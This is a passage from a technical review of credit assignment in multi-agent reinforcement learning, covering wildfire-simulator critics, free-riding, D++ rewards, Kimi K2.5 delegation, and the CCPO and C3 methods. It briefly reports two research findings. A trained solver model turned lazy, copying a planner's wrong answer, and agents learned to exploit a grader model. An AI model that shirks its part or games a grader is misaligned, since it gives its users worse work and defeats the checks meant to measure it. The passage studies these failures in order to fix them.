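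In StarCraft II, Castellini and colleagues could not obtain the rewards for alternative actions, so they tested only the learned version. Its median return was rarely lower than its rivals', and it clearly beat COMA on several maps with mixed units, although high returns did not always bring wins. COMA did better on one map, and they suggest that their agents were pursuing immediate rewards there, the same shortsightedness that undermines their convergence theorem.

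### Why a good fit to returns proves little

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts the team's return, often using R², the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for. But credit is the difference between two predictions for the same situation, and it can be far smaller than the error in either.

Suppose returns vary between situations with a standard deviation of 10, and an agent's better action adds 0.5. A critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 has an R² of 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. If its errors for the two actions are independent, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8, which is nearly six times the gap. The critic then ranks the worse action higher about 43% of the time. A critic that predicted the average return for each situation, regardless of the agent's action, would have an R² above 0.99 and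 would give every action a credit of zero.

A critic can also have a low R² and still assign exactly the right credit if it is wrong by the same amount for every action in a situation, since that error cancels. R² does not distinguish such errors from those that affect credit.

A second difficulty is that the critic only receives the outcome of the action the agent took. Suppose an agent picks action A 80% of the time and B the rest, and the team earns 10 when it picks A. A critic that values A at 10 fits this observation perfectly whether it values B at 5 or at 15. A's credit is 10 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = +1 if B is valued at 5, and 10 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15) = −1 if B is valued at 15. Moghaddasi proves more generally that if nothing restricts the form of the critic, its value for an untaken action can change by any amount λ without affecting the fit, and the credit of the action taken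 then changes by −pλ, where p is the probability of the untaken action.

Eight agents with 20 actions each can act in 25.6 billion combinations, and the team observes the outcome of only one at each moment. More data could in principle make the counterfactual accurate, if the agents tried every combination in every situation. A neural network estimates the unobserved outcomes by generalizing from other moments, so the accuracy of the credit it assigns depends on how well it generalizes.

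### Four reward signals in a simulated wildfire

The wildfire simulator FLARE can replay any moment, so Moghaddasi could directly check the credit a critic assigns. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 map for up to 100 steps. At each step, an agent picks one of 20 actions, each combining a move with a way of fighting the fire. Moghaddasi used MAPPO to train eight policies with each reward signal, each from a different random seed, and tested them all on the same 30 new fires. The burn scores below are averages over the middle four of the eight policies, and lower scores are better.

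| Signal | What an agent receives | Burn score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed difference reward | The burning its firefighting prevented in that step | 20.9% | 19.1–22.8% |
| Local reward | The number of cells it treated in or next to the fire | 24.7% | 24.0–25.8% |
| Shared reward | The team reward | 26.6% | 26.1–26.9% |
| COMA-style critic | The critic's value for its action, minus its own average | 27.0% | 26.6–27.4% |

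When Moghaddasi compared policies with the same seed, the replayed difference reward beat the local reward in all eight pairs, and the local reward beat the shared one in all eight. The local reward credits an agent for treating a cell even when this saves nothing or a teammate has treated the same cell. Individual feedback therefore helped even when it was crude, and measuring the agent's actual effect helped further. The critic also gives each agent its own feedback, but its policies did no better than those with the shared reward.

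Replay kept its advantage after Moghaddasi changed the rules so that ground crews had to carry their water and could start a fireline from burned ground. The burn scores were 11.3% with the replayed difference reward, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the shared reward. In a test under earlier rules, policies trained with replay also did better than those trained with the shared reward or the critic in five kinds of fire. A scripted strategy with a full view of the fire did better than the replay-trained policies in two of the five, one with several ignition points and one with extra aircraft.

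The critic's result should be read with more caution. The first three signals differ only in the reward, while using the critic also changes how MAPPO computes advantages. Four of the eight critic-trained policies had also stopped learning. The program limited the scores that determine each action's probability to between −10 and 10, and once all the scores are outside that range, small changes to them don't affect the probabilities. Two of these four policies ended up repeating the same action and had identical results on all 30 fires.

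Freezing does not fully explain the failure. Without the limits, most of the policies kept learning, but the critic still produced a worse burn score than a shared reward retrained alongside it (27.3% compared with 26.6%), and its score was worse in all eight pairs. When the critic was also trained on one-step replays of untaken actions, the score fell only to 26.9%. Twelve other critic settings were tested under the earlier rules, and none beat the shared reward.

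### Replaying with the same luck

Fire spreads at random in FLARE, so two replays of the same moment can differ even if every agent acts the same way. Suppose 60 cells burn in a replay with a crew's work and 45 in a replay without it. The crew appears to have done harm, but the difference may be due to chance alone.

The remedy is to use common random numbers, which means giving both replays the same random draws. A cell that catches fire in one replay then also catches fire in the other, unless the crew's work makes the difference. If G and G′ are the two outcomes,

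Var(G − G′) = Var(G) + Var(G′) − 2 Cov(G, G′).

Using the same random draws for both outcomes leaves their expected difference unchanged but makes them rise and fall together. This increases their covariance, which reduces the variance of the difference. If each outcome has a variance of 100, the variance of the difference falls from 200 with independent draws to 2 with shared draws that produce a correlation of 0.99.

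In FLARE the effect was much larger. Moghaddasi took 32 saved moments under the earlier rules and computed the one-step credit of all eight agents, which gives 256 cases. The variance of the credit was 934 times as large with independent draws as with shared draws, so a program using independent draws would need about 934 times as many replays to reach the same precision. Firefighting can never increase burning in this simulator, yet 46.9% of the credits were negative with independent draws, compared with none with shared draws.

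Some of the 934-fold difference comes from agents that treated no cells, whose credit is exactly zero when the draws are shared. The difference was still 677-fold in the cases where removing the agent's work changed how the map was treated.

The default "no suppression" can mean deleting the agent's treatment of the map, having it make the same move without fighting the fire, or having it stay where it is and do nothing. All three gave identical credit in each of the same 256 cases, but the test covered only the immediate effect. Staying in place left the agent in a different position in 243 of the cases, which could matter later in the episode.

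The three defaults could also differ when one agent blocks another. An aircraft cannot drop water next to a ground crew, so a crew that walks into the target area blocks the drop. The training reward removes the crew's treatment from the counterfactual step but keeps its move and the blocked drop in both the actual and counterfactual steps, so the crew is not penalized for blocking the drop. The baseline here depends on the crew's own move, and the reward is not strictly order-preserving. A default of staying in place would penalize the crew for the lost water. None of the 256 cases involved such a conflict, so it may be rare.

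### Grading the critics

Moghaddasi then tested the critics of the four policies that had not frozen. For each critic, the program saved eight moments. From each moment, it tried all 20 actions of each agent and played the episode to the end 16 times per action, with the same random draws for every action. COMA's formula was then applied to these measured returns instead of the critic's values, to calculate the credit. The table shows root-mean-square errors in thousandths of a unit of return.

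| Critic | R² for returns | Error in predicted returns | Error in credit | Size of measured credit | Credit error ÷ measured credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 9 |
| Seed 4 | 0.91 | 15.9 | 1.79 | 0.12 | 15 |
| Seed 7 | 0.95 | 11.6 | 1.12 | 0.07 | 16 |
| Seed 8 | 0.94 | 13.4 | 2.09 | 0.17 | 12 |

All four critics would pass the usual test, but their errors in predicting returns were roughly 80 to 160 times the size of the credit they were supposed to detect. Their errors in estimating credit were only about a tenth to a sixth as large as their errors in predicting returns, so much of the prediction error must have been common to all of an agent's actions. The credit errors were still 9 to 16 times the measured credit, so giving every action a credit of zero would have been more accurate.

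These ratios understate the critics' error because chance differences between replays inflate the measured credit. Using more replays reduces this inflation. With 64 replays per action, at moments earlier in the fire, the critics' credit was 20 to 42 times too large.

Overly large credits would do little harm by themselves, because PPO rescales the advantages in each batch. If a critic multiplied every credit by nine, the agents would learn the same thing. But in 19 to 47 of its 64 cases, each critic gave some actions more credit than others even though all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, and rescaling can't correct that error. Most of these cases came late in the fire, when an agent's choice may no longer matter. At earlier moments, with 64 replays, each critic had at most six such cases.

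The critics also ranked the 20 actions in almost the same order for every agent, whether hand crew, bulldozer or aircraft, although they received each agent's identity, type and position. The median rank correlation between agents was 0.98 to 0.99. Moving left may take one agent towards the fire and another away from it, so a single ranking is unlikely to suit them all. Untrained critics produced rankings that were just as similar across agents, so training had not made the rankings more specific to each agent. In a small trial with three seeds, using separate outputs for each agent type and training on replays reduced the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.30, but the burn score was still 26.9%.

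Moghaddasi's study shows that the critics' credit was far too large and barely distinguished between agents, but not how often the critics ranked a worse action above a better one. Even with 256 replays of every action for one critic, more than 300,000 in total, the measured credit was too noisy to meet the precision standard set in advance. Shared draws probably help less over a whole episode than over one step, because the two fires diverge and the same draw no longer decides the same event.

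All of this evidence comes from one simulator and one style of critic. FLARE may also be an unusually hard test, since a single action by one crew has very little effect on a fire that burns for up to 100 steps. The same critic errors would matter less in a task where one action often decides the result.

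## When agents learn to contribute too little

An agent may contribute little even when its credit is measured perfectly. It may be free-riding or lazy, or the team may not need it, and in that last case a low contribution is the right outcome.

### Free-riding among twenty agents

Suppose twenty agents each choose to work or idle. An agent that works adds 10 to the team reward but loses 1 from its own reward. If the agents split the team reward equally, a working agent gets back only a twentieth of the 10 it adds, or 0.5, so working leaves it 0.5 worse off. All twenty idle and get nothing, although each would get 9 if they all worked.

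Other ways of dividing the total fail too. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström studied rules that depend only on the team's output and share out exactly that amount. He proved that when agents can vary their effort continuously, no such rule makes the best level of effort an equilibrium. The example shows why. If one agent idles, the total falls from 200 to 190. To keep an agent working, its share must fall by at least 1 when it idles. But the total doesn't show who idled, so all twenty shares would have to fall by at least 1. Together they would have to fall by at least 20, but the total has fallen by only 10. With ten agents or fewer, an equal split would keep everyone working in this example, because each agent can only work fully or not at all.

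Holmström's solution is to let an outsider keep the money when the team falls short. For example, each agent could get 10 if the total reaches 200 and nothing otherwise. An agent that idles would then save 1 but lose 10. But one agent's accident would leave everyone unpaid, and an agent that expects a teammate to idle has no reason to work.

A difference reward avoids this fragility by also using information about what each agent's own work added. The table assumes that the other nineteen agents work.

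| Reward rule | Reward for working | Reward for idling | Gain from working, after the cost of 1 | Total reward if all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 200 |
| Bonus only if the total is 200 | 10 | 0 | +9 | 200 |
| Difference reward, default "idle" | 10 | 0 | +9 | 200 |
| Difference reward, default "work" | 0 | −10 | +9 | 0 |
| Full team reward to every agent | 200 | 190 | +9 | 4,000 |

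Under any fixed default, as under Groves's payments, effort is worth 10 to the agent even if some teammates idle. The agents receive all 200 units if the default is "idle" but nothing if it is "work", in which case they would leave if they could, unless the designer added a fixed wage. A wage of 2 each would keep all twenty working at a total cost of 40 units, leaving 160 for whoever runs the team.

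An agent can idle without free-riding. If the private cost of working were 12 instead of 1, an agent with a difference reward would rightly idle, because its work adds only 10. A bonus for effort itself could make it work anyway, at a net loss.

The last row of the table is practical only when the rewards are numbers in a training program. A program that receives the undivided team reward has no incentive to free-ride, and it faces no individual penalty unless the designer adds one, such as a deduction for each word a language model generates. Free-riding could return if the designer averaged the team reward over the agents but penalized each agent in full for its own words. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, write that a shared reward encourages free-riding among language models, but without an individual penalty the behavior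 is closer to laziness.

### Agents that stop practising

A difference reward would not obviously have helped the weaker soccer player in Sunehag and colleagues' 2017 example, which stopped shooting because its shots lowered the team's score. Suppose the stronger player scores with 60% of its shots and the weaker one with 20%, but practice would raise the weaker player's rate to 70%. Each time the weaker player takes a shot that its partner could have taken, the team loses 0.4 goals on average. The choice of default action does not change that gap, so even exact credit discourages the weaker player from practising. The credit is correct for the player's present skill, but the value of practising depends on what its shots would be worth later. If practice could never raise its rate above 60%, leaving the shots to its partner would be efficient.

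Later researchers tried to detect laziness by estimating how much one agent influences the others. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* mentions Jaques and colleagues, who in 2019 measured social influence by comparing probability distributions, and Liu and colleagues, who in 2023 used a model that predicts how the situation will change. Most of the earlier work on lazy agents concerned agents that act at the same time and seldom receive a reward.

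### When removing the agent changes nothing

With a removal default, an agent receives a reward of zero both when its teammates already cover the task and when the task needs more agents than are present, so a zero can mean that there are too many agents or too few.

*Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019) describes a common test in which simulated rovers explore sites on Mars. A rover has to come within a certain distance of a site to observe it, and closer observations are worth more. In the basic version, only the closest observation of each site counts, so a rover gets a difference reward of zero if a teammate is already closer. This is a reasonable signal, because the rover would add more at a site that nobody is observing. It is less helpful when two rovers are equally close, because both get zero and the team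 loses the site if both leave. A Shapley share would give each of them half the value, but shares of that kind also attract surplus agents.

In a harder version, each site needs several rovers at once. A lone rover at a site that needs three gets zero, the same as it would in empty desert. A different fixed default wouldn't help, because nothing the rover does at that site changes the team reward. Shapley shares computed only from smaller teams don't help either, since those teams can't observe the site.

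The problem gets much worse as the number of rovers needed at a site rises. Suppose each of 12 rovers picks one of ten sites at random. A rover will find at least two others at its site about 30% of the time, but at least five others only about 0.3% of the time. If the site needs six rovers, a rover that goes to the right place gets no reward on more than 99 visits out of 100, and it will probably learn to go elsewhere. Going elsewhere is sensible for that rover as long as its teammates aren't coming. The fault is in the team's joint behaviour, which no single rover can correct.

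### D++ and imagined partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding agents to the imagined team instead of removing one. Their reward measures how much better the team would have done if there had been n extra copies of agent i, all doing what it did:

D++ = [G(the actual team plus n copies of agent i) − G(the actual team)] / n.

Dividing by n makes the reward larger when fewer partners are missing. Zerbel and Tumer (2020) point out in *The Power of Suggestion* that setting n to −1, which removes one copy of the agent, gives the ordinary difference reward.

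The program adds copies one at a time until the reward is no longer zero. Once enough real agents have arrived, extra copies add nothing and D++ falls to zero, so the program also calculates the difference reward and uses it when it is at least as high. Here is what happens at a site that is worth 12 and needs three rovers, ignoring their distances from it:

| Rovers at the site | Team reward | Difference reward | D++ | Reward each rover receives |
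|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12/2 = 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12/1 = 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rover now has a reason to stay at the site, and a rover alone at a similar site has a reason to join it. A fourth rover still gets no reward.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested this with 12 rovers and ten sites, each of which needed either three or six observers. They also tested teams of nine rovers of different types on 15 sites. Rovers trained with D++ did better than those trained with the shared reward or the ordinary difference reward, which worked poorly when sites needed more rovers or different types. For the mixed teams, the charts plot performance against the number of team-reward calculations, which is fairer to the simpler rewards because D++ needs more calculations per trial.

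However, D++ is not order-preserving. Suppose a team has only two rovers, which can visit either the site that needs three or two ordinary sites worth 5 each. If both rovers wait at the large site, D++ gives each of them 12 for a task the team can never finish, so neither gains by leaving. If they went to separate ordinary sites, each would get only 5, but the team would earn 10 instead of nothing.

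Zerbel and Tumer address this with a supervisor that chooses the imagined partners. In their task, agents have to watch every side of a building-like polygon, so a hexagon needs six agents and a triangle needs three. When an agent is alone at a hexagon, the supervisor can supply partners that do nothing, which makes the reward zero. At a triangle, it supplies partners that complete the task, so the agent learns to go there. They report that teams learned the desired behaviour more reliably when the supervisor chose partners this way. However, the supervisor needs to know which joint tasks are worth attempting, which the agents were supposed to learn.

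In mixed teams, a copy of the agent may be the wrong partner. If a site needs one rover of each of three types, a hundred more rovers of the same type won't complete it. Dixit and colleagues therefore record which types of imagined partner have produced a reward, and favor types that have often worked. They choose partly at random so that the program keeps trying others. In tests with ten rovers and 18 sites, this method outperformed random choices of partner by over 40%, and it continued to do well with up to 15 types.

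They also report that rovers using ordinary D++ failed to coordinate in mixed teams. This is hard to reconcile with the good results Rahmattalabi and colleagues got for such teams, unless their 2016 experiments used imagined partners of other types.

### A lazy partner in language-model training

Agents can become lazy even when they take turns and a poor contribution makes the next agent's job harder. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, a planner and a solver took turns working on math problems, and the solver became lazy. Both are the same language model with different instructions. The researchers trained them with ReMA, which uses a version of GRPO that gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

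One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver sent a blank reply and then copied 2,520 as the final answer. A solver that had counted the letters itself could have found the right answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Blocking a blank reply or a copy changes them very little. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training with ReMA, the planner's influence grew while the solver's fell almost to zero.

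On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%. That difference is only three problems and could easily be chance. Instructions telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%. Across seven benchmarks, training with ReMA raised the average from 50.2% to 52.0%. More worrying, a single agent trained alone averaged 55.1%. The solver's silence would have been harmless if the planner could do the whole job as well as a single agent, but the pair's lower average suggests that it couldn't.

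#### Dividing by the number of turns

The paper traces part of the laziness to a scaling factor. ReMA divides the credit for each attempt by its number of turns so that long attempts don't dominate training. If a successful attempt has an advantage of +1 and a failed one has −1, each turn counts as ±1/2 in a two-turn attempt and ±1/6 in a six-turn attempt. When both attempts succeed, training therefore reinforces each turn of the shorter one three times as strongly. Attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns on average in the first 20 steps of training.

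The paper adds that if both attempts fail, the short one gets a smaller penalty, but its formula gives the short one a larger penalty (−1/2 rather than −1/6). The division favours short exchanges when the pair is doing better than its average on a question, and long exchanges when it is doing worse. A solver would therefore learn to say little mainly after the planner has made a good start, when its silence does the least harm. The habit could carry over to problems such as "ELLIPSE", where the planner has made a mistake.

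This cause of laziness is unrelated to the default action. The program subtracts the baseline and then divides by the number of turns, so changing the baseline would not remove the division.

#### Rewarding influence

The researchers' method, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns. It also adds a small reward for influence, which it estimates by hiding a turn and measuring how much the probability of the next turn changes. It averages this change over similar turns in other attempts to make the estimate more stable. The paper describes the measure as inspired by Shapley values, but it averages over similar turns rather than over smaller teams.

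When agents are more active, their conversations are longer, and early mistakes can mislead the solver. Dr. MAMR therefore lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again. It rewards a restart if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

With all these changes, the pair scored 78.4% on MATH500 and averaged 58.4% over the seven benchmarks, more than the single agent. Both agents' influence now grew during training. The table shows the percentage of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved when one change at a time was left out.

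| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Dr. MAMR, still dividing by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Dr. MAMR without the influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Dividing by turns seems to matter, but removing the division solves only part of the problem. On every benchmark, leaving out the influence reward hurt performance at least as much as keeping the division did. Some of these differences are very small in absolute terms. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 13.3% and 20.0% is two problems.

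Influence is an imperfect substitute for a difference reward because it measures how much a message changes the next message, not how much it improves the answer. A solver can have a lot of influence by confusing the planner. A solver can also be right to contribute little, for example when the plan is correct and a short confirmation is enough. Dr. MAMR limits the risk by giving influence a weight of only 0.1 and keeping the reward for a correct final answer.

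The researchers also tried having a separate model grade each turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents learning to exploit the grader. ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, while Dr. MAMR remained stable.

### Delegation in Kimi K2.5

Companies that sell teams of language-model agents publish little about how they reward the agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found that public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes agents working in parallel but doesn't disclose whether the companies train those agents to coordinate. The survey's clearest public example of such training is Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

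The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describes an orchestrator that can split a task among sub-agents working in parallel. Training can go wrong in two ways. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator does everything itself. In "spurious parallelism", it creates many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The reward has a term to counter each of these problems:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

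The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over the course of training, which leaves only the quality of the result.

Serial collapse resembles the weaker soccer player's refusal to shoot. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 80% of the time alone but only 70% of the time when it delegates, because it is still bad at dividing tasks. With a reward of 1 for success, it will work alone and never get better at delegating. A bonus of 0.2 for delegating raises the expected reward for that option to 0.9, compared with 0.8 for working alone, so the orchestrator practises delegating. If practice raises its success rate with delegation to 90%, it will continue to delegate after the bonus ends. If the rate never rises above 80%, it should go back to working alone, and leaving the sub-agents idle would then be efficient.

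While the bonus lasts, it can make the orchestrator prefer a worse result, so it is not order-preserving. The term for finished subtasks doesn't fully prevent waste, since a sub-agent can finish an unnecessary subtask. Reducing both weights to zero removes these incentives by the end of training, although the orchestrator could keep habits it learned earlier.

The sub-agents don't learn, because they are fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training. The program treats their replies as part of the orchestrator's environment. The Kimi Team gives unclear credit and unstable training as its reasons for this design. Credit is unclear because the team's answer can be right even if some sub-agents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. When only the orchestrator learns, the team reward is also its own reward, so the credit doesn't have to be divided. Keeping the sub-agents fixed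 prevents them from learning to be lazy during this training, but also from learning to be better teammates.

Training also limits the number of "critical steps", which measure how long a task takes when sub-agents work in parallel. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose a task consists of three searches of ten steps each. One sub-agent doing all three would take 31 steps, including one for the orchestrator to assign the work, while three sub-agents would take 11. Adding a fourth that repeated one of the searches would leave the count at 11. The measure therefore gives the orchestrator no reason to create redundant sub-agents, but doesn't penalize it for the computation they use. Whether an extra sub-agent is wasteful depends on how useful that computation would be elsewhere.

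In broad searches for many items, the swarm raised the F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, from 72.8% for a single agent to 79.0%, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures don't separate the effect of the rewards for delegation from the rest of the swarm's benefit, or show whether training the sub-agents too would have done better. Moonshot has since raised the limit from 100 sub-agents in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6, according to the survey. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites a July 2026 technical report on a newer model, Kimi K3.

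## Teams of language models: deleting a message or resampling it

Kimi's developers trained only the orchestrator, so they did not have to divide credit among the agents. Training every agent in a team of language models requires working out what each one contributed. The methods in earlier sections need some changes to do this, because a language model's action is a whole message that other agents read and answer.

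There are too many possible messages to list, so a program can't average over all of them the way COMA averages over actions. It can only sample other messages that the agent might have written.

A difference reward also keeps the other agents' actions as they were, which no longer makes sense when those actions respond to the message being changed. Suppose a planner writes a plan, a solver reads it and writes an answer, and only the answer earns a score. If the program replaced the plan but kept the answer, the score would stay the same, so every plan would get a credit of zero. The solver therefore has to write a new answer to the new plan, with its policy held fixed instead of its action.

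However, replay is easier with text than with most tasks, because a program can go back to any message in the record, change it and let the later agents continue from there.

The program can delete the message, or have the same agent write other messages and average the results. Suppose the planner writes plans A and B equally often, and the solver is right 80% of the time after plan A, 60% after plan B and 50% with no plan.

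| Baseline | Credit for plan A | Credit for plan B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan deleted (50%) | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Plan resampled (70% on average) | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Like the baselines discussed earlier, both deleting a message and resampling it can improve training only by reducing noise, as Ben-Gal and Tong prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026).

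### CCPO: comparing with the solver alone

Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO), a method by Li and colleagues, measures a planner's contribution by deleting its plan. The planner and a solver attempt each math problem together several times, and the solver attempts it alone, without the plan, the same number of times. The planner's raw credit for an attempt is the pair's score minus the solver's score in the matching solo attempt. If answers score 1 or 0, the credit is +1 when only the pair is right, −1 when only the lone solver is right, and 0 otherwise.

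The solver has no removal default, because without it there is no answer to score. If a designer counted a missing answer as wrong, the solver's difference reward would equal the team reward. Resampling avoids this problem because the solver can always write another answer. Li and colleagues instead reward the solver with a blend of the pair's score and the solo score, giving the pair's score more weight when plans have been useful. With their settings, this weight changes little. If plans raise accuracy by 5 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight is about 0.52.

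The results vary by model and by test. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and on AMC23, a much smaller set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
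| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better than the shared reward on MATH500 with all four models, but only by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. With a different optimizer and the model Olmo 3 7B, it scored 84.4% on the same test, compared with 87.0% for the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO also used extra solo attempts that the shared reward does not require.

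When the experimenters removed the planner from three of the trained pairs, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the solvers were making some use of the plans. The experimenters report no such test for pairs trained with the shared reward, so the drop doesn't show that CCPO made the plans more useful.

It is also unclear how CCPO's comparison could help the planner. After some rescaling, the program compares each attempt's credit with the average for the same problem. The solver's average solo score is the same for all these attempts, so it cancels out, and the solo scores contribute only chance variation. Suppose the pair is right in its first two attempts and wrong in the last two, while the lone solver is right, wrong, right and wrong. The raw credits are 0, +1, −1 and 0. The pair was right in the first attempt and wrong in the fourth, but both get the same credit because of solo attempts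 that had nothing to do with either plan. If the program subtracted the average solo score instead, the planner's final advantages would be the same as under the shared reward.

### C3: writing the message again

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, propose resampling. Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. The team attempts a problem with its current policies, and the program records everything the agents write.
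2. The program restores the record up to a decision point, meaning a moment when one agent is about to write a message.
3. That agent writes several alternative messages from the same context.
4. The later agents continue from each alternative to the end, once or several times, and the program averages the scores.
5. The credit for an alternative is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.
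6. PPO shifts the agent's policy towards messages with positive credit.

Suppose a planner writes four plans and the solver answers four times using each one, getting 4, 3, 1 and 0 answers right. The first plan's credit is its own average, 1, minus the average of the other three plans, 0.33, which gives +0.67. The same calculation gives the other plans +0.33, −0.33 and −0.67.

The baseline in step 5 estimates the agent's own average score. Leaving out the alternative's own score avoids the shrinkage described earlier, and subtracting a single baseline from the score for the rest of the run avoids shortsightedness. The baseline can't correct a lazy agent that always sends a blank reply, because all of that agent's alternatives are blank too.

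To check C3's credit, Chen and colleagues ranked four alternative plans at each of 100 decision points, using four continuations per plan, and compared the result with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations per plan. Where the scores differed enough to give a ranking, the average rank correlation was 0.69. Two separate references correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest agreement this test could show. A critic trained on the same kind of rollouts from 400 other decision points reached 0.29, and up to four times as much data did not bring it up to C3's level. The critic was a small text encoder, and a larger model might predict better, but the result fits Moghaddasi's finding that critics assign credit poorly.

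C3 also gave better results in training than MAGRPO and MAPPO, the two methods that use only the shared reward. A planner and a solver, both based on Qwen3-4B, solved 82.8% of MATH500 after training with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO. Each method used five random seeds and a limit of 512 tokens per message.

C3's lead nearly disappeared when the message limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens. With the longer limit, the pair solved 88.5% before any training, more than any trained pair had solved with the shorter limit. C3 raised this to 89.5% and MAPPO to 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed. Part of C3's large lead under the shorter limit may therefore come from learning sooner to finish within 512 tokens. Neither comparison included a method that deletes messages, so they don't show that resampling trains a better team than deletion.

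### The first message in a long chain

The credit for an early message becomes harder to measure as the team gets longer. If a program samples n alternatives and spends B continuations on them in total, the noise in one alternative's credit has variance

σ²n² / (B(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the score for a given message. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and in teams with 2 to 10 decision points the measured noise was within 10% of it. But the formula covers only the noise, and the differences between messages also matter.

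Chen and colleagues split each message's four continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The table gives results for the first message in each team. The middle columns show the variances of scores that range from 0 to 1.

| Team | Real differences between alternatives | Noise in a four-run average | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
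| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem. The success rates for its alternative messages have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 28 in the two-agent chain. To rank the messages as reliably as in the two-agent chain, the program would need roughly 200 continuations of each instead of four. That may not be worthwhile for an agent whose wording has so little effect on success. Agents later in the chain could have more influence, but the test did not cover them.

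### What deletion adds to the credit

Chen and colleagues argue against deletion because it changes what the later agents read. A solver that has always received a plan suddenly gets none. In the example with plans A and B, deletion gives each plan 0.2 more credit than resampling does, which is the average score with a plan (0.7) minus the score without one (0.5). This offset is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change the messages' ranking by credit. Running the team more times gives a more precise estimate of the offset but does not shrink it.

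A large change in what the solver reads need not produce a large offset. If the solver does equally well with or without a plan, the offset is zero.

Offsets differ between decision points, which distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose the same team also has an editor, whose better message leads to a right answer 75% of the time and whose worse message leads to one 65% of the time. If the program deletes the editor's message, the next agent has no draft and is right only 20% of the time.

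| | Better message | Worse message |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, deletion | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Editor, deletion | +0.55 | +0.45 |
| Planner, resampling | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Editor, resampling | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Deletion gives even the editor's worse message more credit than the planner's better one, although the planner's choice of message matters more. The same applies to SHARP, which masks a worker's output.

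The offset doesn't depend on which message the agent wrote, so it does not bias either agent's training, although the paper calls it a bias. It does matter if someone uses the credit to decide which message contributed most to the answer. The offset is also useful for deciding whether the team needs an editor at all, and resampling leaves it out.

The researchers estimated the offset at one decision point in each of 150 math problems by deleting the first message in a three-agent team. They focused on 52 points where the first message strongly influenced the final answer and its alternatives differed in value. At those points, the offset averaged +0.02 because positive and negative offsets nearly cancelled, but its average absolute value was 0.20. Some of that magnitude is due to chance, since each estimate of the score with the message present came from just 16 runs.

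They also compared leaving a deleted message empty with replacing it with a fixed placeholder, so that the agent still appeared to have taken its turn. The results did not differ detectably (p = 0.92). This suggests that the exact form of the default may matter little, but the comparison covers only one role in one untrained team.

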